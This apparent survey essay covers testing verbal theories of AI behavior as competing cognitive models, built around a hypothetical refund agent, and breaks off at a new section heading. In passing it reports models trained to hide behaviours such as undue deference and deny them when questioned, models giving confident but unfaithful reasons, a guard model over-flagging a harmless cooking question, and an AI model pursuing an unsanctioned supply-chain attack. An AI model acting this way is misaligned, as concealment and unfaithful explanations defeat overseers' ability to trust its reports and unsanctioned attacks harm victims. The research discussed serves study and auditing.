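# Testing natural-language theories of AI behavior as competing cognitive models

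## Verbal theories of AI behavior and the idea of a cognitive model

A verbal theory of AI behavior is a short account, in ordinary language, of what an AI model does and when. People write such theories to decide whether to trust a model with a task, to trace a fault, or to tell a customer why a request failed. AI models now write them too. Psychologists have long worked with verbal theories of human behavior, and they can test these theories by turning them into cognitive models, which are versions precise enough to predict individual responses. They then compare rival models on the same data. Researchers could test theories of AI behavior the same way.

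Take an online shop that has handed its refund requests to an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write text. The agent reads each customer's message, looks at any attachments, and grants or denies the refund. It is the target model, the AI model whose behavior someone wants to explain. Suppose the owner has collected three rule sets, that is, short verbal theories of when the target model does what:

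- Rule set A: the agent grants a refund when the customer reports a defect.
- Rule set B: the agent grants a refund when the customer attaches a photo.
- Rule set C: the agent grants a refund when a refund would be fair.

In an ordinary week, all three might match most of the shop's records, because customers with broken goods tend to photograph them and most people would call it fair to refund a broken product. They differ in less ordinary cases, such as a customer who describes a cracked kettle but attaches no photo. That customer gets a refund under A and none under B, while under C the outcome depends on what the person applying the rule thinks is fair. Which one is correct matters to the owner, because an agent that follows B refuses honest customers who sent no photo and refunds anyone who sends one, whatever it shows.

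### Where rule sets come from

The simplest way to get a rule set is to ask the target model how it decides. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such answers are. They fine-tuned (trained further) two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 hypothetical characters. One character, Macbeth, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers chose the weight he gave each attribute at random and left these weights out of the training text. They then estimated the weights each model used from its later choices and compared them with the weights it reported. The correlation was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini, and it rose to about .75 after the models were trained on examples of accurate reports. It was at most .10 for the original models, which had never seen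 the characters' choices, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result. A correlation of .5 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the real weights unexplained.

Some models will not answer truthfully when asked about their own behavior. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviors, such as undue deference to the user, and trained them not to admit these behaviors when asked directly.

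Human auditors supply other rule sets. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an inquiry into why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. In everyday auditing, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights Generator*, people who debug AI agents typically read a small share of the logs, form a hypothesis and try again.

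That habit misses patterns that show up only across many runs, so researchers have begun using language models to read the logs. In the system that Manglik and colleagues built, some agents read a sample of the log and propose hypotheses, and others check each hypothesis against every run. In one typical finding, an agent answering expert-level exam questions used Python code and got the answer wrong in 112 runs, and in 94 of those the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) applies a similar idea to records of which answers people preferred, compressing them into a short list of principles.

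Few such projects test whether anyone can use the resulting words to forecast behavior. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando*. One language model wrote a decision rule from ten logged cases, and a second model applied that rule to other cases. The second model was the reader, meaning the person, language model or program that applies a rule set to a case and outputs a prediction.

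### Global rule sets and explanations of one answer

Rule sets A, B and C are global, meaning each covers every refund request the agent might receive. Many explanations in AI are narrower. Suppose the agent grants order 4471 and says it did so because the kettle arrived cracked. This explains one answer but implies very little about how the agent will respond to the next customer.

For some purposes, it is enough to explain a single decision. A US lender that turns down a loan application must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines how lenders might produce such notices when a machine-learning model makes the decision. The applicant wants to know about her own loan, and she does not learn from the notice how the model treats other applicants.

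Debugging often starts from one answer too. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator to look into odd behaviors one at a time. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a small random-number function returned values from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The resulting explanation, that the input names caused the mistake, is specific and well supported, but it doesn't establish how Gemma reads code in general.

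Such explanations do not form a rule set, even when each is correct. The refund agent might say it granted one refund because the item was defective, then deny a refund for an equally defective toaster because the photo was missing. Both reasons could be correct, but someone would still have to work out how defects and photos combine. Conversely, a global rule set can predict the agent well across thousands of requests and still be wrong about a single order, such as order 4471.

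A compact global rule can contain words without being a verbal theory. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts short logical rules from classifiers (language models trained to sort texts into categories). The words in those rules label patterns in the classifier's internal state and do not carry their ordinary meanings. In such a rule, "NOT refund" would mean only that the method did not observe the pattern labeled "refund", so a person who read the rule as plain English would misapply it.

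### What makes a theory a cognitive model

*Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* describes cognitive models as translations of explicit verbal theories into mathematics. Translating a theory this way forces the theorist to be specific. *From work stress to disease* shows why this is needed, using cognitive dissonance theory, which predicts that people change their attitudes when these clash with their behavior. The theory doesn't specify whether attitudes change at a constant speed or change quickly at first and then level off, so either pattern would seem to confirm it.

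A standard introduction to the method, Wilson and Collins (2019), *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, works through a case simple enough to follow in full. A person chooses again and again between two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. One verbal theory of what people do is "win-stay, lose-shift": stay with a machine that has just paid, and leave one that has not. To turn this into a cognitive model, the researcher assumes that the player follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks a machine at random. A random pick lands on the rule's choice half the time, so the model gives that choice a probability of

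(1 − ε) + ε/2 = 1 − ε/2.

The number ε is a free parameter, meaning that the researcher estimates it from the data. Rule set A can take the same form. With ε at 0.1, it gives a refund a 0.95 probability of being granted when the customer reports a defect and 0.05 when the customer does not. The researcher can then measure how far the theory fails. A denial after a reported defect counts heavily against it, and a grant counts slightly in its favor. Rule set C cannot take this form until somebody decides which refunds are fair.

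A cognitive model is a theory stated precisely enough to give a probability for each possible response in each case. Researchers use data to test it against rival models. The word "cognitive" comes from psychology, where the method originated, and does not imply that an AI model thinks like a person.

Rival theories matter as much as the theory a researcher favors. For the slot machines, Wilson and Collins also consider a player who presses buttons at random and one who repeats earlier choices out of habit, whatever the machines pay. A researcher who left these out could easily mistake habit for learning. Wilson and Collins also insist that rivals have a real chance of being right and that researchers put equal effort into fitting them. For the refund agent, a researcher who favors A must write B with the same care, and must also consider an agent that grants four requests in five regardless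 of content.

Comparing theories on data carries a risk of overfitting, which happens when a theory matches accidents of the cases used to build it and therefore predicts new cases worse. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the person made. This model fits the data perfectly but doesn't explain how the person chose or predict what they would do in other situations.

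Someone defending rule set A could do the same thing in words. If the agent denied a refund for a scratched lamp, they could add an exception for lamps, and if it denied another on a Sunday, they could add an exception for Sundays. After forty such repairs, the rule set matches every record in the log but is useless for predicting decisions on next week's requests. Rule set C has a related weakness that is harder to spot. Its wording never changes, but anyone who already knows the outcome can usually find a sense in which it was fair.

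The usual remedy for overfitting is to test a theory on cases the theorist did not use. *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* describes the standard version, cross-validation, in which researchers fit models to part of the data and compare how well they predict the rest. The corresponding test for a verbal theory is held-out prediction, which means predicting behavior that played no part in writing or choosing the rule set. By this standard, the 94-of-112 finding about faulty Python code only describes a log, because the runs that prompted a hypothesis in that system are among those later used to confirm it. Statisticians also guard against overfitting by penalizing each free parameter, but an English sentence has no obvious number of parameters to count.

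Researchers have already fitted formal cognitive models to language models and checked them on held-out data. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model of polite human speech in which speakers weigh being informative against being kind and against how they want to come across. The fitted parameters predicted held-out responses with half the average error of randomly drawn parameters (0.03 against 0.06). Researchers have rarely tested verbal theories of AI behavior in the same way.

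### Plausibility, prediction and faithfulness

People tend to accept a verbal theory of AI behavior for reasons other than how well it predicts that behavior. Plausibility is how reasonable a theory sounds to its audience. Prediction is how well a reader can use the theory to forecast what the target model does. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the behavior. A theory can do well on one of these and badly on another.

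Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes plausibility, prediction and explanation in language models' accounts of human decisions, and matches each to its own evidence. Ratings from human judges can show that an account is plausible, and accuracy on held-out choices can show that a system predicts. Wang would credit an account with explaining a decision only if there is evidence that ties it to a stated cause and that a system that merely rationalizes choices could not also produce. Wang's main worry is a system that predicts choices well and then attaches persuasive reasons to them, because it would score well on both prediction and plausibility even though its reasons had no connection to the cause.

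Rules that sound plausible can fail to predict decisions. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a task similar to the refund example, except that humans made the decisions. Expert auditors at a logistics carrier ruled on appeals over damaged parcels, and a language model read 476 records of their work and wrote 62 rules. Five language models then judged test cases, averaging 69.2% correct with the rules and 70.3% without them. The rules had missed conventions that the auditors followed but never wrote down, such as a "C:" at the start of a comment, which signaled approval. Checking whether the rules sounded sensible would not have revealed that gap. The five models may also have applied the rules poorly, since Zha and colleagues report that rules of the same kind did better as program code, although on other cases.

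Self-explanations show the same gap. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model classified points in 20 small datasets and stated the rule it was using. Its predictions largely matched the data in ten of the tasks, but in four of those ten, the stated rule sounded plausible and put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. Anyone who relied on those rules would have mispredicted the model's answers. A model can also produce words that sound like a rule without being able to apply it to new cases. To test whether one language model has grasped another's rule, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, therefore score the labels that the first model's version of the rule yields on new texts.

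Prediction can also succeed without any theory. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a human study in which participants who could predict an AI's decisions could not always name the pattern behind them, and it suggests that some may have learned to predict from a pattern they could not put into words. A reader's accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a rule set until someone checks how well the same reader predicts without it.

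The gap between prediction and faithfulness is the hardest to see from a log. Suppose the refund agent responds only to photos, and 95 of every 100 customers who report a defect attach one, while almost nobody else does. Rule set A will then predict nearly every decision correctly but misidentify the cause. To identify the cause, the owner has to change one feature without changing the other, for example by resubmitting a request with the photo removed. The renamed inputs in the Gemma case serve the same purpose. Karvonen and colleagues treat an explanation as a claim about behavior that experiments can test, and make no claim about the model's internal computation. They also don't treat their investigator's explanations as ground truth, because many are probably wrong in part, however compelling they sound.

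In *Pando* the true cause is known, because the researchers trained it in. They taught small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule over ten fields of information. Some of the models also learned to give a reason that named the fields in the rule. Others learned to give an equally confident reason that named only fields with no role in it. The two kinds of reason have the same form, so their wording gives a listener no way to tell which to believe. (Known rules of this sort also make it possible to test the testing method itself, in what psychologists call a recovery study.)

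A faithful explanation does not necessarily help a reader predict behavior either. "The agent takes photos into account" may be true of the refund agent, but no reader could use it to predict the decision on a single request. Yet researchers sometimes measure faithfulness by how well an explanation supports prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores the faithfulness of a model's self-explanations by how much they help a reader predict the model's other answers, a property called simulatability. Other measures are based on how the model responds when the input is altered. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

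## Turning a rule set into predictions

To compare rule sets A, B and C on next week's requests, the shop owner needs a prediction from each for every request. Suppose a customer writes that a toaster works but smells of burning, and attaches a photo of the receipt. A's prediction depends on whether a smell counts as a defect, and B's depends on whether a picture of a receipt counts as a photo. Rules in a longer set can also conflict. Suppose the owner adds to A that the agent denies refunds to customers who have already had three this year. If such a customer then asks for a refund on a broken kettle, one rule predicts a refund and the other predicts a denial.

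A list of principles yields no predictions until a reader decides which principles apply, what their words mean in the case at hand, and which principle takes priority when two conflict. Readers who decide differently will get different predictions from the same words, so any score depends on both the rule set and the reader's interpretation of it.

### From recorded choices to principles

Much of the evidence on this point comes from preference data, which are records of which of two AI responses somebody preferred. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* runs the method backwards, starting from the judgments and looking for the principles. Formally, it seeks the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

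agreement(p_o, p_M(c)),

where p_o stands for the recorded preferences and p_M(c) for the preferences that a language model M expresses when it judges by c. The reader M is part of the formula, so the best constitution for one model need not be the best for another. The search has five steps:

1. Generate. A language model looks at one pair of responses and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
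2. Cluster. The program turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles whose numbers are close.
3. Deduplicate. It picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest.
4. Test. A language model applies each surviving principle to the recorded pairs. For each pair, the principle gets a vote for the first response, a vote for the second, or a mark of "not relevant".
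5. Filter. The program discards principles that do not help to reproduce the choices and principles that are relevant to fewer than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

To check the finished constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and have the model judge new pairs. In step 4 each principle had its own vote, but here the model sees the whole list and must combine the principles itself. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves the model room for interpretation.

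One of its experiments shows how much the predictions depend on the model that applies the constitution. The researchers took human preferences from a dataset called AlpacaEval and reversed them, so that the worse answer was labeled as better. GPT-4o wrote constitutions from 65 reversed pairs. When GPT-4o also applied them to 65 new pairs, it matched the reversed labels 66% of the time, compared with 27% without a constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a test using only that model would have suggested that they had no predictive value.

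### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, separate three jobs in this procedure. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator applies one principle at a time to a case and votes for one response, for the other, or "not applicable". An executor turns the constitution into a single prediction for the case. A reader, in the sense used here, does the work of both annotator and executor. Clifford and colleagues define four measures:

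- Coverage is the share of cases in which the annotator finds a principle applicable.
- Accuracy is the share of those covered cases in which the principle's vote matches the recorded choice.
- Reconstruction accuracy is the share of all cases in which an executor E predicts the recorded choice: RA(E) = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ(E) = yᵢ]. Here yᵢ is the recorded choice in case i, ŷᵢ(E) is the executor's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 otherwise.
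- Inter-executor agreement is the share of cases in which two executors make the same prediction, right or wrong: Agr(E, E′) = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ(E) = ŷᵢ(E′)].

For example, if the principle "grant when the photo shows damage" applies to 40 of 100 refund requests and matches the agent's decision in 30 of them, its coverage is 40% and its accuracy is 75%.

The study used three preference datasets: AlpacaEval, PRISM (conversations on social and ethical subjects) and Chatbot Arena (choices by members of the public). Six language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each took a turn as discoverer, annotator and judge, which gave 18 combinations of model and dataset. Each constitution had 30 principles. Clifford and colleagues then held the principles fixed and changed the executor. One executor was a language model that read the constitution and judged each pair directly. The others worked from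 the annotator's votes. A majority vote counts them, a priority vote follows the applicable principle with the highest accuracy, and two kinds of decision tree learn from training data how to combine them. The table gives the average percentages on held-out pairs for the original principles and for a refined set.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, refined |
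|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5 | 65.5 | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Single decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |
| Many trees combined | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote differ by less than four points in accuracy, yet they disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs, which accuracy alone would mostly hide. Each pair has only two possible answers, so exactly one method is right whenever they disagree. The figures imply that the language model alone was right on about 15% of pairs and the majority vote alone on about 11%.

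Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the language model's accuracy comes from the model rather than the constitution, because it can ignore weak principles and fill gaps with its own preferences. The results of refining the principles support this conclusion. Refinement discards weak candidates early and has the discoverer rewrite middling ones after seeing examples where they succeed and fail. One refined principle, for example, calls for concrete specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity". Refinement raised the majority vote's accuracy by 3.9 points and the language model's by only 1.0, as one would expect if the new wording stated things the language model was already filling in. Discarding bad principles would also help the vote more, because the language model can already ignore them. But in a separate comparison, votes over rewritten principles did better than votes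 over principles that had only passed the filter, so the rewriting itself seems to have helped.

A reader that fills gaps in a text may also make very different texts look equally good. On PRISM, one constitution was mostly about relationships and understanding, while another favored practical advice, such as how to manage cash flow. They scored 65.7% and 66.0% with language models as executors.

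Readers can apply the same principle differently, before their votes are combined. When two annotators from different models both found a principle applicable, they voted the same way 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. A single model that annotated the same pairs twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. So roughly 20 of the 28 points of disagreement between models also appear when one model repeats the task, and changing the model adds about 8. An owner who uses only one model as the reader still has to run it several times.

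### What different readers add and lose

A prompted language model is the usual choice because it can read any text and work through thousands of cases. However, it settles open questions without showing how, and its reading of one rule can depend on the rules around it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether AI responses broke 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules when the model saw a rule inside the full list instead of alone, almost always toward leniency. In one case, a user asked about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, and the response called it generally safe. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke a rule against regulated advice when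 it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

Liao and colleagues also compared each model's verdict on the whole list with the verdict implied by its separate judgments, counting the list as broken if any one rule was. The two conflicted in about 10–30% of cases with two rules and 40–80% with 57. Part of that rise occurs because more rules give more chances for error. A judge that wrongly flags each rule 2% of the time, independently, will flag at least one of 57 rules in about 68% of cases (1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 0.68). The rule-by-rule shifts are therefore better evidence that context changes how a model reads a rule.

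Voting rules avoid this problem because anyone can see how they reach a prediction, but they lose context. A majority vote gives a principle about spelling the same weight as a principle about truth. It also still relies on an annotator to interpret each principle.

A decision tree checks one vote at a time and branches on the result, so it can express exceptions and priorities that a simple count cannot, but it is very inefficient at counting. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree that reproduces a majority vote over d principles (d odd, each voting yes or no) needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves (end points). The path to any "yes" leaf must include at least (d+1)/2 yes votes, because otherwise the unchecked votes could all be "no" and reverse the majority. At most (d−1)/2 votes are then unchecked, so each "yes" leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) combinations of votes. There are 2^(d−1) combinations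 with a yes majority, so covering them all takes at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves. With 29 principles, the tree needs at least 16,384 leaves, which is too many for anyone to read. A tree small enough to read will tend to use a few principles and ignore the rest, even when the target model weighs many small considerations.

Program code applies a rule without adding any interpretation, so two people who run it on the same case will always get the same answer. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), a language model proposes yes-or-no features that a program can compute from the text, and the final rule combines conditions on them with "or". But somebody first has to translate the words into features, which can introduce errors. A program that applies rule set A by searching for "broken", "cracked" or "defective" would miss "my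 kettle leaks" and would catch "it isn't broken, I just don't like it". Code can still be the better way to apply rules, as it was for the parcel-damage rules that Zha and colleagues studied.

People can apply a rule set using common sense and knowledge of the setting, and most verbal theories are written for human readers. But people are slow, and they may be unable to apply a long rule set.

### Two extraction systems and their readers

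GloVE allows people and machines to be compared as readers of rules. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) developed the system and used it in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* to extract rules from two guard models, which screen prompts for harmful content. GloVE first explains individual decisions. A language model proposes concepts that support or oppose a verdict, a second method finds the words that most influenced the guard model, and another language model drops any concept those words don't support. In one case, a guard model had wrongly flagged a cooking question about cutting the heads off fish. The explanation was "harmful" because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context. GloVE then merges similar concepts from many explanations into rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y". To apply a rule, the reader has to check whether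 a prompt contains X and at least one of the listed Ys.

Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of prompts on which the rules and the guard model give the same verdict. Their baseline was GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from individual words. For the guard model Granite Guardian, GloVE's fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% across seven datasets, and GELPE's from 22% to 71%. For LlamaGuard, GELPE did better on five of the seven datasets and tied on another.

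The comparison of GloVE and GELPE includes no baseline that always gives the more common verdict, and the results show why one is needed. On the BeaverTails dataset, each method matched LlamaGuard on 73% of prompts. But on the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, GloVE scored 0.70 and GELPE 0.16. GELPE's rules probably reached 73% by giving the common verdict nearly every time.

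Gajcin and colleagues also asked 18 people from their own organization to predict a guard model's verdicts on ten prompts from the dataset XSTest. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those who saw GELPE's rules 58%, a difference that was not significant. When applied automatically, GloVE's rules matched the two guard models' verdicts on 74% and 60% of XSTest prompts. The study had no group without rules, so it cannot show whether either set helped, and 18 people are too few to detect a modest effect. Gajcin and colleagues say that participants struggled to understand the rules.

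The *J-Miner* experiments are more revealing because the researchers kept the rules fixed and changed only the reader. The rules combine up to 16 yes-or-no variables, each recording whether a particular pattern is present in the classifier's internal state. Across six two-way tasks, such as spotting spam, rules with one variable reproduced an average of 76.7% of the classifier's decisions, and rules with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. Rules of the same size about literal words reproduced 71.7%. Always giving the more common answer reproduced 50% to 57%, depending on the task.

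The researchers then trained a small text model, the reader, to estimate the 16 variables from the text alone, so that the rules could run without the classifier. Fidelity rose to 91.1%, and to 93.3% when they also trained the reader on the classifier's verdicts. Errors in the variables should have lowered fidelity, yet the first version of the reader got an average of 3.7 of the 16 variables wrong per text, and the second got 4.2 wrong. When these errors changed a rule's numerical score, they moved it toward the classifier's verdict 86% of the time in the first version and 91% in the second. The reader seems to have inferred the verdict from the text and estimated variables that fit it. The same small model reached 92.8% when it predicted the verdict directly, without a rule, so the rule made no detectable contribution to accuracy.

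### Vague words as missing content

*J-Miner*'s rules are explicit, but the reader still supplied part of the answer. With rule set C, the reader supplies almost all of it, because C doesn't state which refunds the agent treats as fair. Two readers who disagree about whether fairness requires proof can both apply C correctly and predict opposite outcomes for the cracked kettle without a photo.

This gap can make C look better than it is. If the refund agent and the reader are both language models that learned from similar text, they may share a sense of fairness, and the reader can then predict the agent's decisions by using its own judgment. Suppose the reader gets 81 of 100 decisions right with C and 80 right with no rule set (the no-theory baseline). The word "fair" has then added almost nothing to the reader's accuracy. *Inverse Constitutional AI* reports a similar result for the original,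 unreversed AlpacaEval preferences, where language models agreed with the human choices about as often without a constitution as with one.

The owner can repair C by specifying when the agent treats a refund as fair, for instance when the item arrived faulty and the customer complained within 30 days. The new version is a better theory than the old one because the agent's decisions could show that it is wrong.

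Longer and more carefully written texts leave similar gaps. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave three models the whole OpenAI Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Any two models agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of responses. One response laid out a homeschool science curriculum that omitted evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 found no false statement in it, but Claude 4 Sonnet held that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements they examined to different readings of the text, and few to carelessness. Judging compliance is a different task from predicting behavior, but both require deciding what the words of a rule cover.

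Models disagree far more about how to apply some rules than others. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, one at a time, to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share exceeded 85%.

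### Checking the reader

These results suggest several checks for anyone who scores a rule set, the first of which is to use several readers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Judge Newsom, who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can refer to decorating land, maintaining it or altering it, and a single confident answer hides the other possible readings. The owner should choose model readers from different developers, because some models are consistently stricter than others. In *SpecEval* (2025), GPT-4.1 was the strictest judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most lenient on the same written specifications. At least two of the readers should be people.

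The second check is to report how often readers agree, alongside their accuracy. Suppose two readers score 84% and 82% with rule set A and agree on 93% of requests. With rule set C, they score 81% and 62% and agree on 58%. An owner who saw only the first reader's results would think A and C were nearly equal.

The third check is to measure ambiguity separately for each rule, since the average can look good even when one rule is highly ambiguous. He et al. use entropy, −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), where P(y) is the share of readers who give answer y. With five readers and two possible answers, entropy is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when one disagrees with the rest, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

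Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a measure that also indicates where the trouble lies. For the refund agent, each reader would answer two questions about a case: does the rule imply a grant, and does it imply a denial? "Yes" then "no" gives the reader a score x of 1, "no" then "yes" gives 0, and any other pair gives ½. If x̄ is the average over all ℓ readers, the disagreement on that case is

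d = 4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/ℓ) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²,

where xₖ is the score of reader k and s² is the variance of the scores. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and averaging it over cases gives the ambiguity of the rule. The first term on the right is large when individual readers cannot tell what the rule implies. The second is large when readers are sure of their answers and differ. For rule C and the cracked kettle, ten readers who split five to five without hesitation would give d = 1, all of it from the second term.

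Dong and colleagues simulated the readers with language models. Across 20 university speech policies, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with disagreement among real people, which is good enough for a first pass but not to replace people. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is worked much worse. On a set of policies designed so that apparent clarity didn't match actual disagreement, the models' ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

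High disagreement can come from a faulty reader or from an incomplete text, and the two call for different repairs. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people who worked separately from a short definition agreed fairly well on a judgment about AI reasoning (a kappa of 0.659, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). A model judge failed to reproduce that judgment. Since people could use the definition, the fault lay with the model or its prompt. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examined the grading of Thai bar-exam essays. Human examiners and language models divided in the same way each time the grading rules did not address a point, and every side's reading was consistent with those rules. Replacing a reader would not have helped, because the rules were incomplete.

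When a rule's wording is the problem, rewording it can help a great deal. He et al. changed a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty into one that they must not "promote or condone" them. Entropy, measured with one model that applied twelve styles of legal interpretation, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But the rule's meaning also changed, since a cake recipe complies with the new rule but does nothing to oppose cruelty, as the old one required. In a theory of behavior, a change in a rule's meaning changes its predictions, so the theory's owner has to test the reworded rule again on requests that were not used to reword it.

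## Choosing what behavior to hold out

Fresh requests are enough to test one reworded rule. But if the owner compares ten wordings on them and keeps the best, that wording must be tested on new requests, since it may just happen to suit the ones used to choose it. A verbal theory therefore needs three sets of cases: one for writing the rules, one for choosing among wordings, and one for a single final test.

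### Three sets of cases

The author sees only the writing set and drafts rules from it. The owner then scores the drafts on the selection set and keeps the best version of each rival. The owner opens the final set only after every rival has its final wording, and scores each rival on it once. With 1,000 logged requests, a reasonable division might be 200 for writing, 300 for selection and 500 for the final test. Numerical models usually get most of the data for fitting, but here the writing set is small because a person can read only so many requests closely, and the final set is large because more requests give a more precise score.

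A small selection set may fail to separate a good prompt wording from a poor one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether claims had support each got 16 of 24 development cases right. On 120 held-out cases, their scores differed by 8.34 percentage points.

### Overfitting without parameters

Adding exceptions is not the only way to overfit a rule set. Picking the highest scorer from many wordings also favors whichever one happened to suit the cases at hand. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) gives an estimate of the size of this effect. If k candidate texts are all exactly as good as the starting text, the best of them will still appear to beat it by about

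σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)],

where σ is the standard error of a candidate's measured gain and each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Suppose each rewording of rule set A changes the prediction for 16 of 100 requests and is as likely to spoil a prediction as to fix one. Then σ is 4 points, and the expected maximum of 20 draws is about 1.87. The best of 20 worthless rewordings will therefore look about 7.5 points better than the original.

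Prompt optimization provides evidence that this happens in practice. A program repeatedly edits a model's instructions and keeps the edits that raise its score. These instructions tell a model how to do a task, whereas a rule set describes what a model does, but the selection problem is the same. In one experiment in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, an optimizer accepted one of 20 edits. The score on the selection set rose from 0.620 to 0.776, while the score on held-out questions fell by 3.22 points. In *SPLICE* (2026), the winning prompt in one set of runs beat the starting prompt by 59.9 to 54.0 on validation cases but only by 56.3 to 56.2 on test cases.

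Part of the gain usually carries over to new cases. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 points on test cases. The owner cannot tell from the selection score alone how much of a gain is real. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) states formally that a score on the data used to choose a text is valid evidence only if the selection process is stable or the finished text is also tested on fresh data.

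The same problem returns if the owner dislikes the final score, rewords a rule and tries again with the same cases, because the final set has then become a second selection set. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites statistical work showing that repeated queries to one validation set can destroy the guarantees it was meant to provide. Fresh cases are easier to get here than in psychology, where each new test needs new participants. The shop can write another 500 requests and run them through a copy of the agent.

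### A ladder of harder tests

New requests from the same shop are the easiest held-out test. A rule set could pass it and still fail when customers, products or policies change. The tests below are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

| Held-out behavior | Example for the refund agent | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of the same kind | Next week's requests | Forecasts while the mix of requests stays the same |
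| New phrasings | The same complaints, rewritten as formal letters | A claim that the rule concerns content and not style |
| New domains | Canceled flights instead of broken kettles | Use of the rule in that domain |
| Changed incentives or task rules | A weekly limit on total refunds | Forecasts of how the agent will respond to a similar policy change |
| Deliberate edits to the input | The same request with the photo removed | A claim that the edited feature affects the decision |

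A rule set can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one, so each test supports only its own claim. For example, rule set B might pass the test with edited requests because it correctly identifies photos as a cause, yet predict ordinary requests poorly because the agent also weighs the item's price, which rule set B leaves out.

Failure in a new domain may show only that the rule set has a limited scope. Rule set A could be accurate for household goods and useless for flights, where there is no item that could arrive broken. The author should state the intended scope before the test. Otherwise, someone could declare flights out of scope after seeing the results.

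### Fitting under one design, predicting under another

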